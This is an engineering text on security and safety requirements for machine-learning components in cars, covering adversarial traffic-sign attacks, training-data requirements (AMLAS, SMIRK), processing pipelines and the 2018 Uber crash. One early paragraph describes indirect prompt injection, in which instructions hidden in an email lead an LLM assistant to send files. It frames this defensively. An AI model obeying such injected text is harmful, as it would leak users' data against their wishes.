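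In model copying, or model extraction, an attacker reproduces a model's behaviour, often by sending it many inputs and recording the answers. An online service that answers unlimited queries is an obvious target. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 AI practitioners, found that the six attacks researchers study most can all apply in practice, but that research on model copying makes assumptions that do not match practical use. In a car, the owner or an analyst with a spare part may be able to read the model from the hardware instead. The loss is mainly financial, although an attacker can also use the copy to practise other attacks.

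Systems built on language models face a further attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system will read. The model receives both its developer's instructions and the contents of a web page or email as text, so it may follow a command in an email as if the user had given it. The risk depends on who can supply the text and what the system can do. An outsider has little opportunity to attack an assistant that only summarises a company's own manuals, but anyone who knows the right email address can try to attack one that reads incoming mail and can send files. A requirement for the email assistant could be: "The assistant shall send no file to an address that the user has not approved, whatever an incoming message contains." Conventional software can enforce this rule even if the model follows a hidden instruction.

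### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Most research on manipulated traffic signs tests models in isolation. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took published attacks that hide a real sign from the system and tried them on four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands. They assumed an attacker who can print and attach material but knows nothing about the car's software, and who therefore prepares the attack on a publicly available model and hopes it also works on the car.

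The team recreated three attacks and prepared each using two public models. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. Testing each of these five pairs of car and sign with every attack and model made 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

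| Attack | Success on other models, as first published | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time overall, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications. The attack with the highest published success rate never worked, while the one with the lowest worked every time in one combination. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition.

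The average of 6.67% is a poor basis for a security requirement, because an attacker who knows which combination works will use that one. For the owner of the vulnerable car, the relevant figure is three successes in three drives. ISO/SAE 21434 similarly suggests using the highest feasibility rating among attack paths that lead to the same result.

The failures are also less reassuring than they look, because no successes in three drives is compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues made only three drives because changes in the afternoon light can affect the result.

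### Cars that store signs

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, because they stored the type and position of a detected sign until they had passed it.

This makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work during the whole approach. A single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. It also makes it easier to fake one, because the fake has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack succeeds on stretch *i* with probability *fᵢ*, then:

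P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

P(fake sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

If the car has a 50% chance of recognizing a sign, real or fake, on each of five stretches, it misses a real sign on 3% of approaches and accepts a fake one on 97%. A test on single images would put both rates at 50%.

The team applied these formulas to the hiding and faking versions of SIB. On the model it was designed for, the hiding version worked on 87% of images, about three times as often as the faking version. Over whole approaches, however, the success rates were 45% for hiding and 88% for faking. Testing on single images exaggerates the danger of hidden signs and understates the danger of fake ones, so a manufacturer cannot treat it as a cautious substitute for testing the car.

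Storage cannot fully explain the low success rate. The one car that did not store signs also resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two attacks did store them. Wang and colleagues could not examine the manufacturers' software, so other causes remain possible. Their formulas also treat the stretches as independent, as Pai's calculation does with successive images. But every combination on the real cars either worked on all three drives or failed on all three, which suggests the results within an approach are closely linked.

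The low speed may also have helped the cars by giving them more time to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding a sign in each second, independently of the others, it would hide the sign for the full 50 metres on about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and about two-thirds at 30 mph. A requirement for normal roads therefore needs to be tested at the speeds cars drive on them.

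### A vague requirement and a tailored one

A general catalogue might require that "the traffic sign system shall be robust against adversarial attacks". The digital attack on the classifier and the printed attacks on the four cars would both count as tests of this requirement, though they involve different attackers and measure different things.

For a hypothetical car that sets its own speed from signs, a tailored version could be:

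"The attacker can place one printed object of up to one square metre beside the road and practise on a car of the same model, but has no access to the target car or its software. On dry roads, by day and night, at 30 to 100 km/h, no object that most people would recognise as something other than a traffic sign shall make the car change its set speed on more than one approach in 100."

The first sentence describes the attacker. The second specifies the conditions, the measure and the limit. The measure is the speed the car adopts over a complete approach, so it includes the effect of storing signs. The limit applies to each object separately, because an average over many weak attacks could hide one that always works. The clause about what people recognise excludes convincing copies of real signs, such as the projected ones BSI describes. These copies need their own requirement on how the car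 uses context.

To support the limit for one object, testers need about 300 independent approaches without a speed change. Wang and colleagues spent more than two hours on 42 drives with each car, so 300 would take more than 14 hours. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) points out that attack paths from the threat analysis can serve as test cases, so they help testers choose the objects.

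The limit of one in 100 is harder to justify than an error rate from a fault tree, because nobody knows how often attackers will put up posters. A poster also stays in place, so if 500 cars of the same model pass it every day, a success rate of one in 100 means five wrong speed changes a day. Engineers can rely less on this number by limiting the harm, for example by requiring that the car never brake hard because of a sign alone.

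### When the test goes out of date

Testing a system against a fixed set of attacks shows only that it resists those attacks, and the set can quickly become outdated. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a new kind of fake sign that only 21% of the 121 people they asked took for a real one. In simulation, it made a car stop unnecessarily in all ten runs, while the older attacks they compared it with never did. A manufacturer who tested the car against only the older attacks would therefore have passed it.

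The new attack also worked outside the simulator, succeeding 97% of the time on two commercial cars, with ten drives for each scenario. The rate for hidden signs was much lower, at 6.67%. We would expect this difference if cars store whatever they detect, but the attacks and test conditions also differed. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon and covered one type of fake sign on each car.

One reply is to require adaptive testing, in which testers develop new attacks against the particular system and its defences. The tailored requirement above could add: "A test team with full knowledge of the design shall spend 20 working days searching for such an object before each major release." The number of days matters because a pass means only that this team found nothing in that time. A more skilled team might have found such an object, and two laboratories can reach opposite verdicts on the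 same car. Fixed tests are easier to repeat and compare, so they are still useful for checking that an update has not undone an earlier defence.

The requirement can also specify when to review the threat model. Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the architecture or the expected attackers change, when the system gains a new key or security decision to protect, or when someone publishes an attack on a related component. Manufacturers would have to watch for such publications for as long as they support the vehicle. Breier and Hou do not count the hardware as resistant to an attack until the necessary evidence exists. The same rule would suit learned components, since a new model has no record of resisting attacks until somebody has attacked it.

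### From the security analysis to the safety analysis

Security analysts and safety engineers often study the same accident. According to the software-testing company LDRA, ISO/SAE 21434 takes its safety impact ratings from ISO 26262, so both groups can give a crash the same severity rating. If an attack could injure someone, the analysts can therefore report it to the safety engineers as another cause of a hazard. The analysts can in turn use the hazard analysis to identify which errors an attacker would most want to cause, such as making the system read a 30 km/h sign outside a school as 80.

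The likelihoods do not transfer in the same way. ISO 26262 considers how often people are exposed to a situation, but an attacker can wait for the worst moment or create it. A feasibility rating of "medium" is also not a probability, so engineers cannot enter it in a fault tree next to the failure rate of a wire. They can instead assume the attack happens and calculate whether the rest of the system still prevents the accident. Another option is STPA-Sec, which *UniSTPA* (2025) describes as a way to bring security into STPA.

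Safety measures may not stop an attacker. Breier and Hou cite research in which processors certified for ASIL D, with duplicate cores that check each other, were still vulnerable to deliberately induced faults. Duplicate cores protect against random faults because these seldom affect both cores in the same way, but an attacker can aim to cause the same fault in both.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, carry out both analyses together for a car's camera-based perception. They describe the system once, then rate each weakness of the neural network as a hazard and as a threat. The two ratings can differ: they give implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker could provoke them on purpose. They rate a sticker that makes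 another vehicle look like empty road as a high risk, and give the attack medium feasibility because the attacker has to get close.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are based on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider group of experts. They rate training-data poisoning as highly feasible because injection is easy, but they do not specify where the data come from. Their analysis leaves out the training pipeline as an asset, although the poisoning attack would begin there.

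## Requirements on training data, hyperparameters and the trained model

Gaps in training data can make a system dangerous even without an attack, because a learned component's behaviour is hard to predict in conditions the data does not cover. Engineers therefore derive data requirements from the ODD.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring learned components, specifies four properties of the data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate them with a hypothetical stop sign detector for British roads:

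- Relevant data come from surroundings and equipment like those in use. The example uses German images, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have and show that the camera is comparable to the car's.
- Complete data include every viable combination of the conditions in the ODD.
- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class. The example requires equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the developers merge them into one class. They also discard surplus speed limit signs.
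- Accurate data have correct labels. The box around a stop sign has to enclose all of it, including any part hidden behind something else.

Merging the wildlife warnings meets the balance requirement by changing the model's task. This is acceptable only if the car should react the same way to a deer warning and a cattle warning. Equal numbers suit training better than testing, which needs realistic proportions.

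### Finding missing combinations

Paterson and colleagues describe the conditions with six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign. In their example, a check of the data shows too few images with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

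Counting each condition separately can leave gaps undetected. The table below uses invented image counts for two of the six features.

| Rain | Normal light | Bright light | Dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 900 | 700 | 4,000 |
| Light | 1,100 | 300 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Medium | 700 | 60 | 340 | 1,100 |
| Heavy | 590 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 4,790 | 1,270 | 1,440 | 7,500 |

Every condition appears in at least 600 images, so the data would pass a requirement of 500 per condition. It would fail a requirement of 200 per combination, because three combinations have too few images, including heavy rain in the dark, which has none. Developers can record more images, create synthetic ones or exclude the combination from the ODD. Synthetic rain would need the same realism check as in the traffic sign audit.

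Requiring 200 images for every combination of all six features would mean 345,600 images for each type of sign. A requirement that needs fewer images would cover each of the 183 pairs of values and add larger combinations that experts consider dangerous. Paterson and colleagues add such combinations, for example a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, to the data for the final test.

### Keeping the frames of a video together

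These counts mean little if most of the images are successive frames of a few videos, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

Suppose developers randomly assign 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing. A test frame has no neighbour in the training set only if the frames before and after it are both in the test set, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The other 96% of test frames have a near copy in the training set, so a model can score well by memorising the training images.

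Developers can prevent this by assigning each video to a single set, much as the traffic sign team advised for scenes. A tailored requirement might be "No drive shall contribute images to more than one set, and no street in the test set shall appear in the training set."

### The six stages of AMLAS

The data requirements are the third of six stages in AMLAS, whose full name is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems:

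1. Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, without assuming any particular technology.
2. They translate these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
3. They specify, collect and check the data.
4. Developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and select a model using internal test data.
5. Testers check the selected model on verification data, which the developers must not have used.
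6. Engineers integrate the model into the system and test the whole.

Each stage produces an argument with evidence, and together these form an assurance case for the component.

The translation in the second stage can lose information. The stop sign detector has to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues combine these limits into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed signs, false detections and the fit of the boxes, so a strong result on one could hide a weak result on another. They therefore want developers to show that a model with that score also meets the three limits.

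### SMIRK, a braking system in a simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, and publishes the software, data and complete assurance case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects the image if it is unlike the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian, the second accepts the image, and the image passes a plausibility check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

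The team limited the ODD to a rural road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. The hazard analysis found that the car might fail to detect a pedestrian or might brake for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the car fails to detect, but can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

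From these hazards came six performance requirements. The table shows four of them, with results on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | First network alone | With the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
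| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The other two requirements limit the position error to 50 centimetres and set a minimum speed of ten images a second. SMIRK met both easily. Its largest error was 12.8 centimetres, and its longest processing time was 52 milliseconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but it failed the one in the last row of the table. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and the complete component had them in 2.3%. It passed in the test report only because the report used a limit of 3%. The score in the first row also needs careful reading, because the team divided the number of recognised pedestrians by the number of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Adding empty images would lower the score even if the network made no mistakes.

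The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The team checked the 93% figure in a feasibility study and in system tests, but did not derive it from a safety target.

Under four robustness requirements, SMIRK must perform as required throughout the ODD and recognise pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. These requirements set no limits of their own, and the team tested them by comparing results across groups of images, such as those showing running pedestrians or children. The complete component did worst on pedestrians partly outside the picture, missing 22% of them. Such pedestrians appeared in only 0.5% of the images, so they hardly affected the average.

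### What the pedestrians in the data had in common

SMIRK has 20 data requirements, and a table links most of them to the performance and robustness requirements they support. The data requirements cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, every viewing angle, all types of pedestrian in the ODD and different degrees of occlusion. Each label's box must contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% too large in either dimension.

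To balance the data, the team had to choose which population to match. Men make up 39% of Sweden's population but 57% of the pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles. The team started from the death figures and then raised the share of women to reduce possible gender bias, ending with 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children.

The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the team ran 616 scenarios with each. They kept all frames from a video in the same dataset and used each figure in only one dataset. Three adults appeared in the development data, two in the internal test data, and a woman, a child and a male construction worker in the verification data. This makes it much harder for the model to pass the final test by memorisation.

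It also left the training data incomplete. The full dataset included every type of pedestrian, as required, but the training set had no construction worker. When the team switched on the second network, the number of missed images of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600. These made up 92% of the additional misses. A completeness requirement should therefore specify which set it applies to.

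Some results also depended on how the team counted errors. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the labelled box by at least half:

IoU = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by either box ≥ 0.5

If a distant child's box is 4 pixels wide and the network places it 2 pixels to one side, the IoU is 0.33 and the detection counts as false. The same shift on a box 40 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.90. Braking for the child would still be right, so a false detection in this test does not always mean ghost braking.

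In system tests, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second. Better training data would not have helped, because the network had already recognised the pedestrian. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes in the other tests. However, a simulated road contains only what someone puts there, so these tests provide little evidence about how SMIRK responds to animals, shadows or roadside litter.

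### Catalogues and instructions for labelling

BSI's QUAIDAL is a draft catalogue for the quality of training data. heise online's *Data quality* describes its ten criteria, such as representativeness and diversity, with 143 metrics and methods for checking them. The catalogue responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires relevant and representative data for high-risk systems. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI methodological guidelines on data quality in AI systems presented*, developers choose the modules that suit their project.

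QUAIDAL would help a team like SMIRK's find a measure for "representative", but the team would still have to decide whom the data should represent and how large a deviation is acceptable. The European standards body ETSI has since published a shorter set of 18 metrics. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

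Labels need their own requirements because annotators can disagree about which label is correct. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, give the example of a pedestrian's reflection. If some annotators label reflections as pedestrians and others do not, the model is trained on contradictory labels.

In this method, the company that needs the data and the company that labels them first fill in a card together. The card covers the system's purpose, its operating context, legal limits, tools and classes, quality checks, and who may change the instructions. The companies then write individual rules for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions. An invented example of an edge-case rule is: "If a person is visible only as a reflection, the annotator shall draw a box and label it 'reflection'. A second annotator shall check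 every such box."

Peng and colleagues tried the method on an automotive project and checked which of 18 known types of labelling error it addresses. Measuring how many errors it prevents would require a trial with annotators.

### Five settings and what they change

A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose, whereas training determines the model's weights. The term usually refers to training settings, such as the number of passes through the data (ten for SMIRK), but choices made before and after training matter just as much to a tester.

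Input resolution limits the distance at which the model can detect objects. With SMIRK's camera, a child 1.2 metres tall is about 13 pixels high at 80 metres, and would be fewer than seven at half the resolution. In its first results, SMIRK recognised 99.4% of children within 80 metres but only 76% of those farther away, which suggests this effect. Engineers should specify the resolution together with the greatest required distance, and repeat the test at that distance if either changes.

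The decision threshold is the minimum confidence at which the system accepts a detection. Raising it reduces false detections but increases misses. SMIRK's developers chose 0.448 to keep false detections to 0.1% of images on their validation data, where the only object other than a pedestrian was a cylinder. On the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres, the false detection rate within 80 metres was 0.42%. The team should record the threshold and the data used to choose it, and measure both types of error again on new objects.

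Class weights make errors on some classes count more during training, for example to reduce missed pedestrians. They also change what the model's confidence means. For a yes-or-no decision, if the true probability of a pedestrian is *p* and missed pedestrians count *w* times as much, an ideally trained model gives the confidence:

q = w · p / (w · p + 1 − p)

With *w* = 9 and *p* = 0.1, *q* is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept objects with only a 10% chance of being pedestrians. Developers who change the weights therefore have to choose the threshold again and repeat the tests.

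The random seed determines the random numbers used in training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the examples. Fixing it makes a training run easier to repeat but doesn't improve the result. Trying many seeds and keeping the best model can mislead testers. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such models will pass, assuming independent results. Developers should record how many models they tried, and testers should check the chosen model on data that played no part in the choice.

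Compression makes a model smaller or faster, often by storing its weights less precisely. SMIRK's network has about 7.5 million parameters and takes up 14 megabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. Using one byte would halve the size but leave only 256 possible values for each stored number. Compression may change answers close to the threshold, so testers need to check the compressed model's performance, including on rare groups, on the hardware that will run it.

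### Equally accurate models

After any of these changes, comparing average accuracy is not enough. Two models that each get 99% of 10,000 images right can disagree on up to 200 of them if they make different mistakes. For example, one might miss pedestrians in the dark while the other misses children.

SMIRK provides a measured example, although it compares two versions of the component rather than two separately trained networks. On the internal test data, the version with the second network missed 0.31% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the version without it missed 0.28%. On the verification data, which contains unfamiliar figures, they missed 3.2% and 0.18% respectively. A developer who had seen only the first results would have considered the versions equally good at finding pedestrians.

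Language models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon did in the 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues.

Paterson and colleagues expect several candidate models to meet the same requirements with different mixes of misses and false alarms. They select a model that no other candidate beats on one type of error without doing worse on the other. Several models can meet that rule, so the developers still have to decide which error matters more. They can make that decision without noticing when they adopt a scoring formula. The standard formula in SMIRK's software gives 90% of the weight to an average that includes much stricter limits on how closely the boxes must fit. Borg and colleagues used only the 0.5 overlap limit, mainly because it was easier to interpret.

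### Requiring a result or a method

Requirements can specify what a system does and let its developers decide how. Developers can then adopt a better model without rewriting the requirement, and the focus stays on preventing harm. Prescribing SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 for other systems would make little sense, since it did not give the intended result even on SMIRK's own test data.

Requirements should constrain some development choices because tests cannot reveal every problem. A model can pass a test because its developers trained it on the test images, and the score would not show this. Poisoned training data may have no effect until the situation chosen by the attacker arises. If developers publish a model's weights, users can also retrain it after the tests. The requirements should therefore include rules on separating datasets and checking their sources, even when the model performs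 extremely well in tests.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, restricted the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights anyone can download, because it wanted to avoid publishing a model that extended the frontier of hacking ability. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

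Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's test on real software flaws. A version trained without the removal of hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%, so the removal doubled the failure rate. But the previous model, K3, had solved only 33.3%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

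One likely reason is that general coding skills also help with finding flaws. Another is that the new model may have kept what K3 had already learned, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3. Filtering from the start can work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing capability. K3 is more than 400 times as large, so the result may not apply to it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering has more effect in larger models, but that evidence only covers models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

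A filtering requirement also has to specify what to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents can remove too much useful text. Material about hacking may also help people secure their own software.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the released model on three simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a leading closed model from June and was the first open-weight model to do so. A requirement to remove cyberattack data therefore also needs a limit on the remaining capability. A hypothetical version might be: "The model shall solve no more than 40% of the tasks in the agreed hacking test, both on release and after 10,000 steps of further training on attack material."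 The 40% limit would have to be justified from the threat model, and K3.1 Pro would exceed it on release.

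## Pre-processing, post-processing and redundancy

A model that meets its own requirements can still fail in the product, because other software prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. Suppose a car's camera films a child at the kerb. Software decodes the compressed image, crops away the sky, shrinks the rest to the network's input size and rescales the pixel values. The network returns bounding boxes with confidence scores. More software then discards the boxes with low scores, links the others to boxes from earlier frames and predicts where the child will go. A controller then decides whether to brake.

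### From the camera to the model

The main requirement on pre-processing is to give the model its inputs in the form used in training. A mismatch seldom produces an error message. For example, a network may expect pixel values from −1 for black to 1 for white. If the car's software supplies values from 0 to 1, black has the value that represented mid-grey in training and the picture has half its contrast, which makes the network's answers worse.

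*ML-EXray* (2021) separately measured how four such mistakes affected image classifiers: a different resizing method, colour channels in the wrong order, pixel values on the wrong scale and a rotated picture. Speech models also performed much worse when the software scaled their input differently from the training data.

Smaller differences in image processing can also affect results. Common software libraries decode the same image file into slightly different colours, partly because some use a faster approximation. *SysNoise* (2023) found that accuracy drops when developers train with one library and deploy with another. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites a comparison of mobile devices in which the classification of 14% to 17% of images depended on the device. The causes included compression and the camera's own image processing.

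Testers can check for this by running the same raw recordings through the training software and the car's software. A hypothetical requirement is: "For 1,000 raw reference images, the vehicle's pre-processing shall produce pixel values within 1% of full scale of those from the training software, and the model's decision shall differ for no more than two images." They would repeat the test after any change of camera, compression or library.

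Identical settings can still produce different inputs in training and in use. Developers often train image classifiers on random crops enlarged to fill the network's input, which makes objects look bigger in training than in use. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) found that a network meant for images of 224 by 224 pixels did better when trained at 160 by 160 than at 224 by 224. In this case, the apparent size of the objects had to match, and a requirement for equal resolution would have ruled out the better model.

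Pre-processing can repair some defects, for example by brightening a dark picture, but it can also destroy information. Cropping may cut off a pedestrian at the edge, and averaging several frames to reduce noise may blur a fast cyclist. Software that fills gaps in the data can also hide a fault. If the camera freezes and the software repeats the last good frame, the model receives a sharp, normal-looking picture that is out of date. At 50 km/h, a car travels seven metres during a half-second freeze. The requirement should therefore limit the age of a frame and specify what the car does when no fresh one arrives.

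### From the model to the brakes

Post-processing can correct errors that the model makes in single images. A tracker, which links detections of the same object over time, can keep following a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one frame. It also estimates speed and direction, which are rarely clear from a single image. The six-of-twelve rule for No Entry signs and the sign memory in commercial cars similarly combine several images into one decision.

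The same software can also add errors. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for one object, so post-processing keeps the best box and deletes its close neighbours. If two children walk side by side, it may delete the box around one of them. At ten images a second, a rule that requires five detections in a row delays confirmation by at least 0.4 seconds after the first detection, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels more than five metres.

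These rules change what engineers should require of the model. If a tracker can bridge gaps of up to three frames, the requirement should limit runs of four or more misses, much as the lane-keeping study limited runs of wrong frames. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) asks whether a sensor that identifies an object correctly in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and argues that an error with no effect on safe driving should not count as a failure. Whether an error has such an effect depends on the downstream software. A single wrong label may be harmless with one tracker but cause another to discard everything it had recorded about the object.

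### The 2018 Uber crash

Uber's test cars had a tracker of the second kind. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, one of them struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry road with street lighting, away from any crosswalk.

The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), and it reported no sensor failure. In its full accident report, the NTSB reconstructs how the software classified the woman.

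| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
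| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay still. When the label briefly remained "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane, but she was walking across it towards the car's lane.

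The design also assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, so the software gave them no goal of crossing anywhere else. It could still have predicted a crossing from the woman's movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, which their training covered.

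The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert at the start of that second. When it ended, the software could brake at its permitted maximum only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Braking that hard would not have prevented it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

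A requirement to detect any object on the road from 100 metres would not have revealed the problem, because the software first detected the woman at about 107 metres. A car braking at 7 m/s², Uber's limit for automatic braking, needs about 28 metres to stop from 44 mph.

The braking rules mattered less than the lost tracking history. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. If the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph under that limit, or about 23 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. Braking a few seconds earlier would have prevented the collision.

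After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second suppression and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the original 45 mph.

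Two hypothetical requirements could have covered the most important faults: "When an object's classification changes, the tracker shall keep its earlier positions and use them to predict its path. The path predictor shall treat every pedestrian near the road as someone who may cross it." A better classifier would have made the crash less likely, but the system could meet both requirements without one.

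*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding where to make such repairs. Its example is a simulated car in which a learned pedestrian detector triggers a conventional braking controller. A search over pedestrian size, clothing, direction and weather found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right and in bad weather. As with corner cases, engineers can then improve the model, change another part of the system or exclude the conditions from the ODD, as with extreme fog in the example. They can also make the requirement more precise.

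### When a second channel allows more errors

Uber's car also had a second channel, a separate route from sensing to action. Volvo had fitted an automatic emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation of 20 variations of the crash, the system avoided the woman in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests with a dummy at a British test centre, the car also either avoided the collision or slowed substantially. Uber later changed its radar frequency, worked with Volvo on a priority rule and left the system on. A requirement for a second channel therefore has to cover how the two channels coexist as well as how often each may fail.

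A second channel may permit a looser requirement on the model, depending on how the system combines the two channels. If the car brakes when either channel detects a pedestrian, it misses one only when both channels do, so each may miss more. But a false alarm from either channel triggers the brakes, so each needs a stricter limit on false alarms. If both channels must agree before the car brakes, the effects are reversed.

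The benefit of redundancy depends partly on what the channels share. A duplicate camera helps if a stone cracks the first lens, but fog obscures the road for both cameras. If both feed the same network, its errors also affect both channels. Using two different networks on one camera protects against some of the network errors, but not against a dirty lens. Radar can measure distance even when the sun blinds the camera.

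Different sensors can still suffer a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that delays or freezes data before the car combines it, and calibration faults that shift positions while every sensor appears healthy. The 2020 paper on sensor failures similarly argues against merging cameras, radar and lidar into one channel, because the sensors overlap but do not work independently. It favors separate channels that could each support safe driving alone.

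### The joint failure formula

The benefit of a second channel can be calculated from three numbers: the two failure rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation *ρ* between failures. A correlation of 0 means that a failure in one channel makes failure in the other no more likely. With equal failure rates, a correlation of 1 means that the channels always fail together. The probability that both fail is:

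P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability if failures were independent, and the second adds the effect of shared failures. The formula follows from the definition of correlation alone.

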